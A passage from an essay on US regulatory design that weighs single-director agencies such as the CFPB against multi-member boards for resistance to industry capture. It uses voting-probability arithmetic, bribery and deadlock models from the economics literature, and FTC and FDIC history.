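Sitaraman and Dobkin argue from history that a panel suited the early boards because they spent much of their time deciding disputes, as courts do. Modern regulators mostly write general rules, so that reason is now weak. Levitin goes further in Credit Slips' *CFPB Commission Structure Proposals* (2016), claiming that Congress hardly ever debated the choice and that boards are common for reasons unrelated to their merits. Senator Newlands's speech of 1914 is one counterexample, though its emphasis on judgment and discretion fits Sitaraman and Dobkin's account. Even if the original reason for boards is outdated, that does not make them easier to capture.

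In June 2010, as Congress was finishing Dodd-Frank, the Center for Responsible Lending's *Single Director Not Commission Should Head Consumer Financial Agency* (2010) argued that one strong director would keep the new agency "free from industry influence and costly delays". Sitaraman's *The Political Economy of the Removal Power* (2020) notes that Elizabeth Warren, who first proposed the agency, also came to prefer a single director.

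The industry seems to have agreed with them about what a board would do. In early 2011, Wilmarth writes, the industry's allies in the House introduced bills to put a five-member board in charge of the CFPB, let other banking agencies veto its rules more easily and give Congress control of its budget. Forty-four senators said they would block any director until they got all three changes. Warren attacked another such bill in Common Dreams' *The Banking Industry's Transparent Attempt to Weaken the CFPB* (2015). Bankers would have had little reason to keep asking for a board if they had expected it to be harder to influence.

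Wilmarth also found that the same industry and its allies strongly defended the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which both have single heads. He concluded that the CFPB's opponents disliked its mission more than its structure. The industry apparently wanted a board only at the agency it hoped to slow down. Wilmarth expected a board to bring infighting and deadlock, but his explicit warning about capture concerned the demand for control of the budget.

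Some statistical evidence also supports a single head. Bergman and Fredén (2023), in *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy*, argue that regulators with authority concentrated in one person do better when the firms they regulate have the same interests. Bergman and Fredén only tentatively attribute this to a lower risk of capture.

### One target and one appointment

The CFPB later became the best example of what can go wrong with a single head. Its first director resigned in November 2017, and President Trump put his budget chief, Mick Mulvaney, in charge. Mulvaney did not need to win over any colleagues. *Consumer Under Attack* (2020), a report by Senate Democrats, accused him of turning the bureau from protecting military families and fighting discrimination to "doing industry favors", and said his successor did the same. The report is partisan, but Sitaraman, who favours single heads,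 also writes that the administration began to dismantle the agency from the inside.

Brookings' *The CFPB Where to Go from Here* reports that in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, closed the bureau's Washington office for a week and told employees not to come in. Covington's *Playing Politics with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) notes that the director's original job protection and the bureau's separate funding should, in theory, have sheltered it from sudden political shifts.

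None of this proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since a president may want weaker regulation out of conviction. But if an industry does have an ally in the president, one appointment can give it almost everything it wants from a single-head agency. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Senator Warren's Proposed Anticorruption Agency Should Be Headed By a Multi-Member Commission* (2018) made this objection to another of Warren's plans. A lone director might hesitate to challenge the president who appointed her, while board members can check one another and limit the harm from one bad appointment.

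A single head also makes a bad appointment easier to reverse. President Biden replaced the CFPB's leadership on his first day in office in January 2021. A board with staggered terms could have kept a majority friendly to lenders for another year or more. A single head therefore makes large swings more likely in both directions, which benefits the public only if good periods can repair the damage done in bad ones. A new director can restart investigations quickly but may not be able to recover money from a firm that has since gone bankrupt or rehire experienced staff who have left.

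Boards have also lost some of their protection against sudden change, partly through the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) also warn, in *Disappearing Commissioners*, that dominant chairs are turning several boards into "one-person bands". Boards still differ from single-head agencies in how vacancies are filled. Federal vacancies law lets a president install an acting head at many single-head agencies without a Senate vote, but it does not allow acting members on most independent boards. An industry's friends in the White House therefore usually still need a quorum of confirmed members to get favours from a board, though not to keep it from acting.

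## What it takes to capture a majority, a consensus or a chair

Simple probability is enough to test Kavanaugh's argument that an industry must win over three board members instead of one director. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an industry has a 20 per cent chance of capturing any given official. It then captures a single-head agency 20 per cent of the time. On a board of five it needs at least three members. If it captures each of n members independently with probability p, the chance that it gets exactly k of them is

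P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. With five members and p = 0.2, the industry gets exactly three members 5.12 per cent of the time, exactly four 0.64 per cent of the time, and all five 0.03 per cent of the time. Together that makes 5.8 per cent, less than a third of the figure for a single head.

The board's advantage disappears when p reaches one half and reverses above that. At p = 0.6 the industry captures the single head 60 per cent of the time and the board 68.3 per cent of the time. Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency most members share, whether to resist the industry or give in to it, because they outvote the few who differ. The French mathematician Condorcet used the same arithmetic in 1785 to argue that larger juries reach better verdicts, provided each juror is right more often than wrong. Adding members to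 a regulator could therefore make capture more likely in a field where nearly every qualified candidate comes from the industry.

The formula also holds only if winning over one member makes it no easier to win over the next. Suppose instead that one person chose all five members, and that half the time they think so alike that the industry wins over either all of them or none. The chance of capture is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8%, or 12.9%, which halves the board's advantage over a single head.

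### How the voting rule changes the odds

An industry may want a favour, such as an exemption, or it may want to block something, such as a new safety rule. Under majority rule, either takes three votes on a full board of five. Other voting rules make one easier and the other harder. The table still uses a 20 per cent chance of capturing each person.

| Who decides | Industry can get a favour | Industry can block a rule |
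|---|---|---|
| Single head | 20% | 20% |
| Five members, majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four members and a vacancy, majority | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Five members, four votes needed | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| Five members, unanimity | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| Five members, majority, chair controls the agenda | 3.6% | 22.2% |

Unanimity is the strictest form of a consensus rule, a law or custom under which a board acts only if all or nearly all members agree. It makes favours almost impossible to get, since the industry has to capture all five members. But one captured member can block any new rule, and the chance that at least one of the five is captured is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2 per cent. A vacancy on a majority-rule board also makes favours harder to get and new rules easier to block. The four remaining members can tie, so the industry can block a rule with two votes instead of three, which triples its chance of doing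 so.

A chair who decides what comes to a vote can block a rule alone. If the industry fails to capture the chair, it can still block the rule by capturing three of the other four members. Its chance of being able to block a rule is therefore 20% + 80% × 2.7%, or 22.2%, slightly worse than the 20% for a single head. To get a favour, the industry needs the chair and two others, and the chance of that is only 3.6%. Such a board protects well against favours but hardly at all against capture by inaction. The calculation assumes that the other members cannot force a vote, though real chairs differ in how much of this power they have.

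A legislature could also set different thresholds for different decisions. If an exemption needed four votes but any two members could open an investigation, the industry would have to capture four members to win an exemption or to block an investigation, and would manage either only 0.7 per cent of the time. The United States Supreme Court has a similar rule, under which four of the nine justices can agree to take a case, though deciding it normally takes five. But two overzealous members of a regulatory board could then put a firm through an unjustified investigation.

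### Buying a majority for almost nothing

These figures treat a member's resistance as fixed, whatever the industry offers and whatever her colleagues do. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider who can pay more for decisive votes than for other votes may be able to control a voting body at no cost. An earlier draft (Dal Bó, 2004) explains the method with a story about three neighbours and a property developer who wants to buy their shared green space for very little. The method works the same way on a board of five.

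Suppose an industry wants an exemption that all five board members think is wrong, and each member values the right decision at 100. The industry privately promises to pay each member 101 if she votes yes and her vote changes the result, and 1 if she votes yes and it doesn't.

Each member then considers what the other four might do:

- If none or one of them votes yes, the exemption fails whatever she does, and voting yes earns her 1.
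- If three or four of them vote yes, the exemption passes whatever she does. She loses 100 either way, and voting yes still earns her 1.
- If exactly two of them vote yes, she decides the result. Voting yes costs her 100 and earns her 101.

Voting yes leaves her 1 better off however the others vote. All five members reason this way, and the exemption passes five to none. No member's vote was pivotal, so the industry pays each of them 1, or 5 in total. A single head always decides the result, so the industry would have had to pay her more than 100.

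Together the members lose 500 and receive 5, although they all opposed the exemption and would have rejected it without the offers. Agreeing beforehand to vote no would not help, because each member would still gain by breaking the agreement. The industry would profit from the scheme even if the exemption were worth only 10 to it, whereas a single head would never have sold it for that.

The industry could make the offer to only four of the five members. The exemption would then pass by four votes to one, still no single vote would decide the outcome, and the fifth member could publish an honest dissent. A lopsided result is therefore poor evidence that the majority voted independently.

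The first version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000), conflicts with Kavanaugh's point that a board can go only as far as its middle vote. Dal Bó argues that a single official's own views limit how far an industry can move policy, because she demands more money the further a policy is from what she believes. But if the industry can win each of a series of board votes for next to nothing, it can keep going until policy is exactly where it wants it. The lenders in the earlier example could spend a few dollars to win the three members they needed to abolish a cap on loan fees. Higher salaries, a common remedy for corruption, might not help, since they work by giving an official more to lose than the bribe is worth.

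Dal Bó suggests that the method may help explain why interest groups seem to get so much from politicians for so little money. He cites American data on certain groups whose benefits were around 10,000 times what they had spent. This is weak support, since one would also expect small payments if the politicians already agreed with their donors.

### What the scheme depends on

Few people believe that industries make offers this elaborate, and Dal Bó spends most of his paper removing the assumptions behind this one. He assumes at first that the industry can see how each member voted and that the members believe its promises, including the promise to pay three pivotal voters 303 if the vote is three to two. He also assumes that members care about the result but not about their own votes, and that they cannot make binding agreements with each other.

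Officials must believe that a bribe will be paid, and this is a serious obstacle because nobody can sue to collect one. Dal Bó replies that a large company may deal with a legislature for decades and can build a reputation for keeping its word. A regulated firm can build a similar reputation by consistently finding good jobs for officials who helped it. But it is hard to hint at a job offer that depends on exactly how four colleagues vote.

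The board's advantage returns when offers are simpler. Dal Bó finds that if the industry can only promise money for a yes vote, or money if the exemption passes, the industry has to compensate a majority in full. On the board of five that costs 300, three times the price of a single head, as supporters of boards had assumed.

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows that even simple offers can be cheap when members don't know each other's preferences. In its example, three members vote by majority on a proposal they all dislike. Each member's dislike is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 (the paper uses 0 to 1), and only she knows how strong it is. An outsider who wants to be certain of winning could approach just two members. Each of them would know that the proposal will fail without her vote, so the outsider would have to offer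 each of them 100, or 200 in total.

Approaching all three is cheaper, because each member then thinks the other two may pass the proposal without her. The outsider has the most difficulty when members vote yes only if their dislike of the proposal is below about 67. A member at that threshold has a 44 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote, so her expected loss from voting yes is 67 × 0.44, or about 30. An offer slightly above that wins her over, and then no member has a reason to hold out. The three offers total about 89, whereas a single head with the same range of possible views would cost 100.

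The formula that Louis-Sidois and Musolff derive for this case gives about 104 for a board of five, so the industry would pay only 4 per cent more than for a single official. The discount depends on members not knowing what their colleagues think. If all members of a three-person board disliked the proposal equally and knew it, two of them could rely on each other to refuse, and the industry would have to pay two members in full. Members who know each other well are therefore better protected than strangers who never discuss a case in private, which counts against the open-meetings law that Levitin criticised.

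Personal responsibility also raises the price. Suppose voting yes does a member harm that she values at 30, whatever the result, because a newspaper will report it or because she will be ashamed. In Dal Bó's scheme the industry now has to pay each of the five members at least 30, or 150 in total. A single head would want 130, with 100 for the result and 30 for her own part in it. If the personal harm were 20 instead, the board would cost 100 and the single head 120. A five-member board costs more to buy than a single head once the personal harm from a bad vote exceeds a quarter of the value a member places on the result. Levitin's argument about blame therefore depends on whether people hold each member responsible for her own vote, which makes the board expensive to buy, or hold only "the board" responsible, which leaves it cheap.

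The legal risk of making improper offers grows with the number of people an industry approaches. If each official has a one-in-ten chance of reporting such an offer, the industry faces a 10 per cent chance of exposure when it approaches a single head and a 41 per cent chance when it approaches all five members of a board. This gives boards a real advantage against outright bribery, but it doesn't help against legal influence, because there is nothing to report.

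Secret ballots would also defeat the scheme, because the industry could no longer tell whose vote was pivotal. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless members face strong pressure over their individual votes from a public that can recognize a bad decision. American federal boards have little choice, because the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies with more than one member to keep a public record of each member's final votes. Secrecy would also rule out the published dissents that supporters of boards value. In Dal Bó's account, public votes also let voters remove the members who supported a bad decision and keep the others, though on a regulatory board that job falls to the president and the Senate.

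A rival bidder would also defeat the scheme. But Dal Bó notes that capture can remain free if entering the contest costs even a little, because a second group that expects to lose will stay out. Consumer groups are often in that position, for the reasons Stigler gave.

### Panels that exist to be expensive

Unanimity defeats the pivotal offer completely. If an exemption needs all five votes, every yes vote is pivotal, and the industry in the example would owe 505. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim 2016; journal version 2018) builds a theory on this point. It assumes that every expert on a panel can tell perfectly whether a project is good, so one expert would normally be enough and there is no need to pool what different people know, which is how economists usually explain committees. In the model, the only reason to appoint more experts is to make the panel too expensive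 to bribe.

In their model a firm gains v if the panel approves its project. The project's value to the public, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −S and S, and the firm does not know it. The firm offers each expert a bribe b, payable on approval. An expert votes yes if s + αb is above zero, where α measures how corruptible she is. With one expert whose expected corruptibility is μ, the firm chooses b to maximise

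(S + μb)/(2S) · (v − b)

The first part is the chance of approval, and the second is what the firm keeps. A small bribe raises the firm's expected profit only if μv exceeds S, so firms try to bribe experts when the experts are easily corrupted or the firm has a lot to gain.

Now suppose that n experts must all agree. The project passes only if the least corruptible of them accepts it, but the firm has to offer the bribe to everyone. If μₙ is the expected corruptibility of that most honest member, bribery stops paying once

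μₙ / n ≤ S / v

Each additional member makes the panel harder to capture. The firm has one more person to pay, and the most honest member of a larger panel is likely to be more honest than that of a smaller one.

In one example, μ is 25 and v equals S. If many experts are fairly honest and a few are very corruptible, five members are enough to deter bribery. If all experts are equally corruptible, it takes 25. In this model, variety among members therefore deters bribery much more effectively than adding members. A president who appoints five people with similar careers and ambitions gets only a small part of the protection that five different people would provide.

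Name-Correa and Yildirim also show that requiring written reasons can substitute for having more members. Suppose an expert who approves a harmful project must defend her vote, at a cost to herself of c times the harm. The number of members needed falls as c rises. In the example above, it falls from five to three when c = 3, and bribing a single expert is unprofitable when c is 24 or more. A single-head agency could therefore match a panel if its director had to justify every favour in detail to readers who could recognise a bad excuse.

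Threats increase the number of members needed to deter capture, because a firm has to pay a bribe that succeeds but never has to carry out a threat that works. If the firm in the example could credibly threaten damage equal to its own potential gain, deterring it would take eight members instead of five.

The panel must also be larger when studying a project takes effort. In that version of the model, only one member studies the project. The others can vote yes and leave the decision to her because her no vote is enough to stop a bad project. The extra members are still useful because the firm cannot tell which member is informed and has to bribe them all. The example again requires 25 members. But a regulated industry usually knows exactly who on a board understands its business. Smith warned of this when he advised against giving each industry's expert a seat.

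Two other assumptions make boards look better in the model than they are in practice. In the main version, the firm does not know whether its project is good, while real companies often know more about their products than the regulator does. When Name-Correa and Yildirim let the firm find out, bribery becomes cheaper and the panel has to be larger, because the firm can save its money for bad projects and offer just enough to pass them. The experts in the model also never make honest mistakes, so requiring unanimity never blocks a good project. If each of five members independently misjudged 5 per cent of good applications, a unanimity rule would reject about 23 per cent of them.

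Most importantly, the theory covers a firm that is asking for something. Unanimity can be the best available protection against such favours, but it can also be the worst against inaction, because an industry that wants to stop a new rule has to win over only one member. It will look for the most corruptible of the five instead of having to satisfy the most honest. A larger board makes the industry's task easier, because each new seat is another chance to find someone willing.

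### Deadlock or a single viewpoint

A consensus board may fail to act because its members honestly disagree, as well as because some are captured, and it stays stuck until someone gives way. Members may also agree because they thought alike from the start or because holding out was unpleasant. This suggests a general objection to consensus rules, that they lead a board either to deadlock or to adopt a single viewpoint.

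Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2019) model this choice in *Deadlock on the Board*, although they study company boards that vote by majority. They cite a survey in which 67 per cent of directors said their boards had been unable to decide some issues. Their main result is that a board can keep a policy that every director considers worse than the available alternative.

A regulator with an outdated safety rule could face the same problem. Suppose someone proposes a moderately better rule. One member hopes that a strict licensing system will become politically possible next year, while another hopes for industry self-regulation. Both prefer the proposed rule to the outdated one, but they vote against it because their colleagues would have less reason to replace it later.

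In the model, each policy has a quality between 0 and 1 that all directors value, and a director gets an extra benefit b if the policy is of the type she personally favours. Let v₀ be the quality of the current policy and v₁ the quality of a better one. Let p be the chance that a policy of her favourite type becomes available next time, and δ the weight she gives to the future compared with the present. If no majority shares the same favourite type, the board keeps the worse policy whenever

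p · b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Suppose the current policy has a quality of 0.2 and the alternative 0.6, and that b is 4, p is 0.3 and δ is 2. The left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.9, so the board keeps the worse policy. If directors cared half as much about the future, the right side would rise to 1.4 and they would adopt the better one. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that shorter terms can reduce deadlock. This is a problem for defenders of regulatory boards, who usually want long, staggered terms to slow political change.

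A majority that shares one bias does not have this problem, since its members expect to get their way next year as well. They choose what they like, even when it is worse for everyone else. Donaldson and colleagues find that shareholders do better with a diverse board if directors' biases are small, and with an aligned board if the biases are large enough. The finding about large biases is less reassuring for a regulator, because a board whose members share a sympathy for the industry is captured, however smoothly it makes decisions. One of the paper's remedies, letting current directors help choose new ones, would also let captured members pick like-minded successors.

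Consensus rules add a different source of deadlock, because they give every member a veto. Donaldson and colleagues contrast their work with a model by the political economists Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper. In that model, a policy stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, so members worry about what will become the new default. A member might refuse a sensible temporary exemption for firms in a crisis, because a single colleague could later block the board from ending it.

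The prospect of deadlock can also lead a board to gather better evidence. Ljungqvist and Raff (2020), in *When Does Board Diversity Benefit Shareholders?*, study two directors who want opposite things but also care about making the right choice. Suppose each director values the right choice at 100 and getting her own way at 50, and loses 10 in reputation if she ignores the evidence. If the evidence is only 60 per cent reliable, following it rather than ignoring it gains her 20 from the better chance of a right choice and 10 in reputation. That total of 30 is less than 50, so each votes for her favourite and the board is deadlocked. If the evidence is conclusive, following it gains her 110, so the two agree. Since both lose from deadlock, they have a reason to find conclusive evidence before they vote. Two like-minded directors might have settled for the weaker evidence because it was good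 enough for both.

The model fits Nancy Nord's account of the months when she and one Democrat had to agree on everything at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress had given them deadlines, so failing to agree would have embarrassed both. The model's result depends on both members wanting the agency to succeed. A member serving an industry that profits from every month without a rule has no reason to look for better evidence or to accept it. Ljungqvist and Raff add that a like-minded board does better if directors cannot credibly share what they have learned, which is another reason to give minority members access to the staff and its files.

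Boards with similar members face a further risk called group polarisation, in which people who lean the same way become more extreme after talking to each other. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students for their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans, then had them discuss the questions in small groups until they agreed. The students' mildly favourable view of de Gaulle became more favourable, and their mild dislike of Americans grew stronger. Members of such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and many want to be seen as sharing the group's values. Cass Sunstein and colleagues later found a similar pattern among American appeals judges, who voted more closely along party lines when presidents of one party had appointed all three judges on a panel.

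If five regulators each put slightly too much trust in an industry's data, discussing it may leave them trusting it more. In the opening illustration, discussion can push p above one half, where a board does worse than a single head. A director with five like-minded advisers runs much the same risk, though she can change advisers more easily than a board can change members. Polarisation also works in the other direction, and a board of zealous regulators may agree on rules that no member would have proposed alone.

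Pressure to agree can silence a board member who sees a mistake. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The subjects followed the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the correct answer, they made only about a quarter as many errors. This is a reason to have two opposition members instead of one on a five-member board, even though two can't outvote the other three. A consensus rule lets a lone objector block a decision, but she may give in to avoid being responsible for holding up everyone else's work.

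The 67.2 per cent figure for blocking under unanimity is probably too high, since the same pressure would also lead some captured members to yield to four annoyed colleagues. But a member who benefits from delay can hold out longer than colleagues who want a rule before their terms end. They may offer her a weaker rule to get any rule at all, so an industry can gain a good deal from a consensus board even if it never visibly deadlocks.

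### Who benefits when a board cannot decide

Whether deadlock helps an industry depends on what the law says will happen if the regulator does nothing.

| Matter before the board | If the board cannot decide | Who usually gains |
|---|---|---|
| New safety rule | Firms carry on as before | The industry |
| Investigation or fine | The firm goes unpunished | The firm |
| Repeal of an existing rule | The rule stays | People the rule protects |
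| First licence | The applicant cannot operate | Opponents and established rivals |
| Renewal of a licence | The old licence often continues | The licence holder |

Most businesses may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a regulator that cannot act usually suits them. A consensus rule, a tie or a friendly chair gives them what they want with the least effort. Where a company needs permission before it can start, as with a nuclear reactor or a new medicine, the same deadlock can ruin it, because investors will not wait forever for a product it may not sell. One would expect these companies, unlike those that fear new rules, to want the regulator's seats filled and its members able to work together.

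Firms in the same industry may want opposite things from a regulator. A unanimity rule makes it very hard for an applicant to buy a licence, but it also makes it easy for an established firm to block a deserving newcomer. If approval takes all five votes, the established firm needs only one member to doubt that the newcomer is safe, and it can present its lobbying as caution. A deadlocked Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, would have protected the existing airlines from newcomers as effectively as the actual Board did.

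Renewal rules favour existing licence holders. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, a company that applies on time to renew its licence can generally keep operating until the agency makes a final decision. A board may therefore be unable to close a plant that it could never have agreed to license. Some laws go further and let a company's proposal take effect unless the regulator objects within a fixed number of days, so a tied vote amounts to approval.

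Legislators can use these defaults to decide in advance who loses from a deadlock. If they require a licence before a dangerous product goes on sale, an industry can no longer get its way by capturing one member or the chair alone, and has to win enough votes for approval. On the invented board of five, that would reduce its chance of success from 67.2 to 0.03 per cent under unanimity, and from 22.2 to 3.6 per cent under a chair who controls the agenda. But useful products will also wait whenever the board is short of members, divided or slow, and the firms best able to survive the wait are usually large, established ones.

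## Whether board members are independent of the chair, the president and each other

The arithmetic of board votes holds only if members make up their own minds and get a chance to vote. Some scholars doubt that they do either. They think the number of people at the top affects capture less than who appoints them, who can dismiss them, where the agency's money comes from and who controls the information they see. Five members who owe their seats to the same patron may be as easy to influence as one director, and easier to influence than a director with a secure budget and no prospect of a job in the industry.

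Rachel Barkow, whose argument about dissents Kavanaugh borrowed, made this case in *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010). She accepted the usual arguments for boards, including that an agency with a single head may be easier to capture. But she thought lawyers had become obsessed with whether the president could dismiss an agency's leaders, and had overlooked other features that often matter just as much.

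### Money, jobs and the states

Barkow calls the neglected features "equalizing factors" because she has in mind agencies such as consumer regulators, where a rich industry lobbies on one side and hardly anyone lobbies on the other. The factors include the agency's source of funding, the qualifications its leaders need, the jobs they may take after leaving, and the agency's relations with other federal agencies and with the states. They also include political tools, such as the ability to produce information that politicians cannot ignore, or a public advocate inside the agency.

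Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, recalled that the legislators who oversaw it constantly threatened to cut its budget if it pursued aggressive rules. They made one such threat when the SEC tried to make auditors more independent of the companies they audit. Having five members did not protect the SEC, because a budget cut affects the whole agency. An industry with allies on the congressional committee that oversees an agency may not need to influence the agency's members directly.

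The CFPB avoids this annual threat because its funding comes from the Federal Reserve. Congress can still change the arrangement, and in 2025 it cut the maximum the bureau may draw by nearly half. If the industry captures the agency anyway, secure funding deprives legislators of their easiest way to discipline it.

A ban on working for regulated firms after leaving office makes the industry's job offers less valuable, whether the agency has one head or five. It may also put off good candidates. State enforcement lets state officials act when the federal regulator will not. The federal banking rulings against state mortgage laws removed some of that protection.

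Barkow's main example of how little the traditional features can achieve is the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress gave it a board, for-cause protection and procedures meant to help consumers, but the industry benefited from those procedures instead. Parties with more money are often better placed to use hearings, comments and lawsuits, whatever the size of the board.

Nicholas Bagley replied in *Agency Hygiene* (2010) that Barkow's design features largely fail to address what to do about an agency that an industry has already captured. Congress could rebuild the agency, but he expected a very long wait, because politicians would first need good information about the capture and then the will to act on it. Anyone who wants to fix a captured agency by replacing its director with a board faces the same difficulty.

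Multi-member boards do not always have the other legal protections, so the number of heads may not be a useful guide to how well an agency is protected. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, searched the laws that govern federal agencies for seven features: removal protection, fixed terms, several members, partisan balance, and the power to go to court, to decide cases, and to send budgets or comments to Congress without White House approval. None of the seven appeared at every agency that people call independent. For example, the SEC's law contains no explicit removal protection, and the Federal Reserve Board has no partisan balance requirement.

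Datla and Revesz place agencies on a continuum from more to less independent. They credit boards with encouraging deliberation, continuity and institutional memory, but they also write that by the 1960s it had become clear that boards had the same problems as other agencies, including capture. They studied independence from the president, which an agency can have while depending heavily on an industry. Their survey also covers what the law permits, and board members who are equals in law can have unequal power in practice.

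### How a chair can run a board alone

Members of the early boards managed their agencies together. In 1949 the Hoover Commission, a panel on government organisation led by former president Herbert Hoover, called this inefficient. It wanted chairs to handle administration while the whole board kept its regulatory duties. Harry Truman reorganised many boards this way in the early 1950s, and John F. Kennedy continued the work a decade later.

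Phillips (2023), in *Commission Chairs*, argues that Congress wanted chairs to administer policies set by the majority, but accidentally gave them enough power to block the majority. He examined the laws behind every board in the federal executive branch and found that most boards have a strong chair. Fewer than one in five give the other members any legal power to restrict the chair.

Staff usually begin a new rule by collecting evidence and writing a draft. A strong chair assigns that work and can hire and promote the people who do it. The other members can negotiate over the wording and vote for or against the draft, but they cannot order a different one. At the SEC and several other boards, the head of enforcement also reports only to the chair, which gives the chair more influence than the other members over which firms the agency pursues.

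A chair who controls the staff also controls what information reaches the other members. Feinstein and Zaring describe a chair of the FCC who barred career staff from talking to other members without his approval. The open-meetings law that Levitin criticised also gives a chair a reason to consult staff instead of colleagues, because it covers discussions between members but not a chair's conversations with staff. If an industry gives the staff slanted figures and the chair accepts them, the other members may never learn that anyone questioned the figures.

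A chair who controls the agenda can move policy away from the middle member's choice. Suppose the five members in the earlier example still favour capping a loan fee at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent respectively. The current cap is 8 per cent, and the chair is the member who favours 6. If any member could propose a number, the board would settle on 4. But only the chair can call a vote, and she offers her colleagues a choice between 6 and the existing 8. All five prefer 6 to 8, so it passes, although four of them wanted a lower cap. If lenders persuade her to favour 8, she can keep it by not calling a vote.

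Voting records are consistent with chairs controlling which orders come to a vote. A study of the FCC that Phillips cites found that chairs dissented from or qualified their support for only 119 of 9,279 orders, or 1.3 per cent. A chair who brings forward only orders she likes will seldom have a reason to dissent, though some chairs may also have been good at persuading colleagues.

In December 2021, most of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, openly fought its chair. The board's three Democrats approved a request for public comments on bank mergers. The chair, Jelena McWilliams, a Republican appointed by President Trump, was the only other member. The majority could vote down anything she proposed, but the agency's staff reported to her, and its general counsel refused to let the request appear in the Federal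 Register, the government's official journal.

McWilliams announced her resignation on the last day of the year. Phillips thinks pressure from Congress and the likelihood of a lawsuit contributed to it. McWilliams described the majority's actions as a hostile takeover of the agency. The dispute shows that three votes out of four may not be enough without the chair, but it does not show that any bank asked her to block the request.

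The dispute was possible because the FDIC's chair has a five-year term. At many other boards, a new president can name a new chair immediately, so the chair and the president normally belong to the same party. An industry with influence in the White House can then influence the board's agenda through a single appointment, even if most members belong to the other party.

Phillips notes that the belief that boards resist capture depends on members having equal authority. When they don't, a board protects against favours much better than against inaction, and it protects less well even against favours where it has delegated decisions to staff. To make members more equal, Phillips would give those other than the chair more authority and larger personal offices, and have chairs chosen without the president's involvement. These changes would also make it easier for a majority friendly to the industry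 to overrule a chair who was not.

### Members who leave early

Board members have less reason to stay when their position is weak. Feinstein and Zaring calculated how long 684 people had served on eleven important boards. In the 1980s, members other than the chair stayed for an average of 6.0 years. That average fell in each later decade, to 3.9 years in the 2010s. Chairs' tenure showed no similar decline.

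Feinstein and Zaring suspect that members leave because chairs have taken over much of their power. The timing and the difference between chairs and other members fit this explanation. But the averages cannot separate the effect of chairs' power from that of three other changes over the same period: boards became more partisan, the White House and Congress interfered more in their work, and courts became more hostile to independent agencies.

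Staggered terms limit a president's influence over a board less when members leave early. In a four-year term, a president would fill about 3.3 seats on a five-member board if every member served six years, but about 5.1, enough to replace the whole board, if every member served 3.9 years. This ignores vacancies, which would reduce the number of appointments, but the president would still have much more influence than the long statutory terms suggest.

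Short service also makes the revolving door more important. A member who expects to leave in two years has more reason to think about her next employer than one who expects to stay for six. She also has less time to learn the industry well enough to question its figures. Feinstein and Zaring warn that more former members will join lobbying firms, and they suggest paying members more for longer service and giving them more power over the agenda.

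### What appointments did to the Federal Trade Commission

Presidents seldom have to wait for members' terms to run out to gain a party majority on a board. Barkow reports that from the 1920s, presidents who succeeded someone from the other party typically had a majority within 13 or 14 months, though Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20 months on average. Once the president's party had a majority, the boards tended to follow the president's priorities.

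They often did so without any threat of dismissal. Members from the president's party usually share his aims, and many hope for another appointment. Members from the same party also tend to agree with each other. Barkow cites a study in which party accounted for about three-quarters of the FCC's non-unanimous decisions. An industry that wins over a party's leaders may therefore gain three votes at once.

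The early history of the FTC shows how much appointments can change a board whose structure stays the same. In "Personnel Is Policy" (2019), the economist Patrick Newman studied the agency from 1914 to 1929 and found that the success of business interests there varied with who was appointed.

Edward Hurley, a manufacturer and one of the first members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wanted the agency to advise and help business. Later members were more hostile to business, and after the First World War the FTC published a damaging investigation of the largest meatpackers. In 1925 President Calvin Coolidge appointed William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who thought the agency had oppressed business. His arrival created a new majority, which began to settle more cases privately and informally. The two Democrats objected publicly but were outvoted.

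Republicans had held the White House since 1921, so the FTC's board had delayed the change in policy by about four years. A president could have replaced a single head at the start. But once the pivotal seat changed hands, the new majority got its way despite dissents. It is less clear whether this was capture, because voters had elected a president who openly favoured business, and the new policy was broadly what he had promised.

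President Franklin Roosevelt wanted his own people at the FTC and asked Humphrey to resign in 1933. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him over their differences on policy. Humphrey died the following year, and his executor sued for the salary he had lost. The legal protection that supporters of boards later defended as a barrier to capture began with this case, which concerned an official whom critics considered too friendly to business. For-cause protection makes captured members harder to remove as well as independent ones.

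### How the law of removal changed

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but the only way of removing them it mentions is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before a president dismissed a postmaster (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court described the president's power over executive officials in sweeping terms.

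Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously that Congress could bar the president from dismissing members of the FTC without a good reason. The Court reasoned that, unlike the postmaster, they did not exercise the president's executive power, because they mainly wrote rules and judged cases, work it called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

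The Court later became sceptical of that description, remarking in 1988 that people would by then consider the FTC's powers at least partly executive. In 2010 it struck down an arrangement in which an official and the superior who could remove him both had for-cause protection, but it left the basic protection for boards in place.

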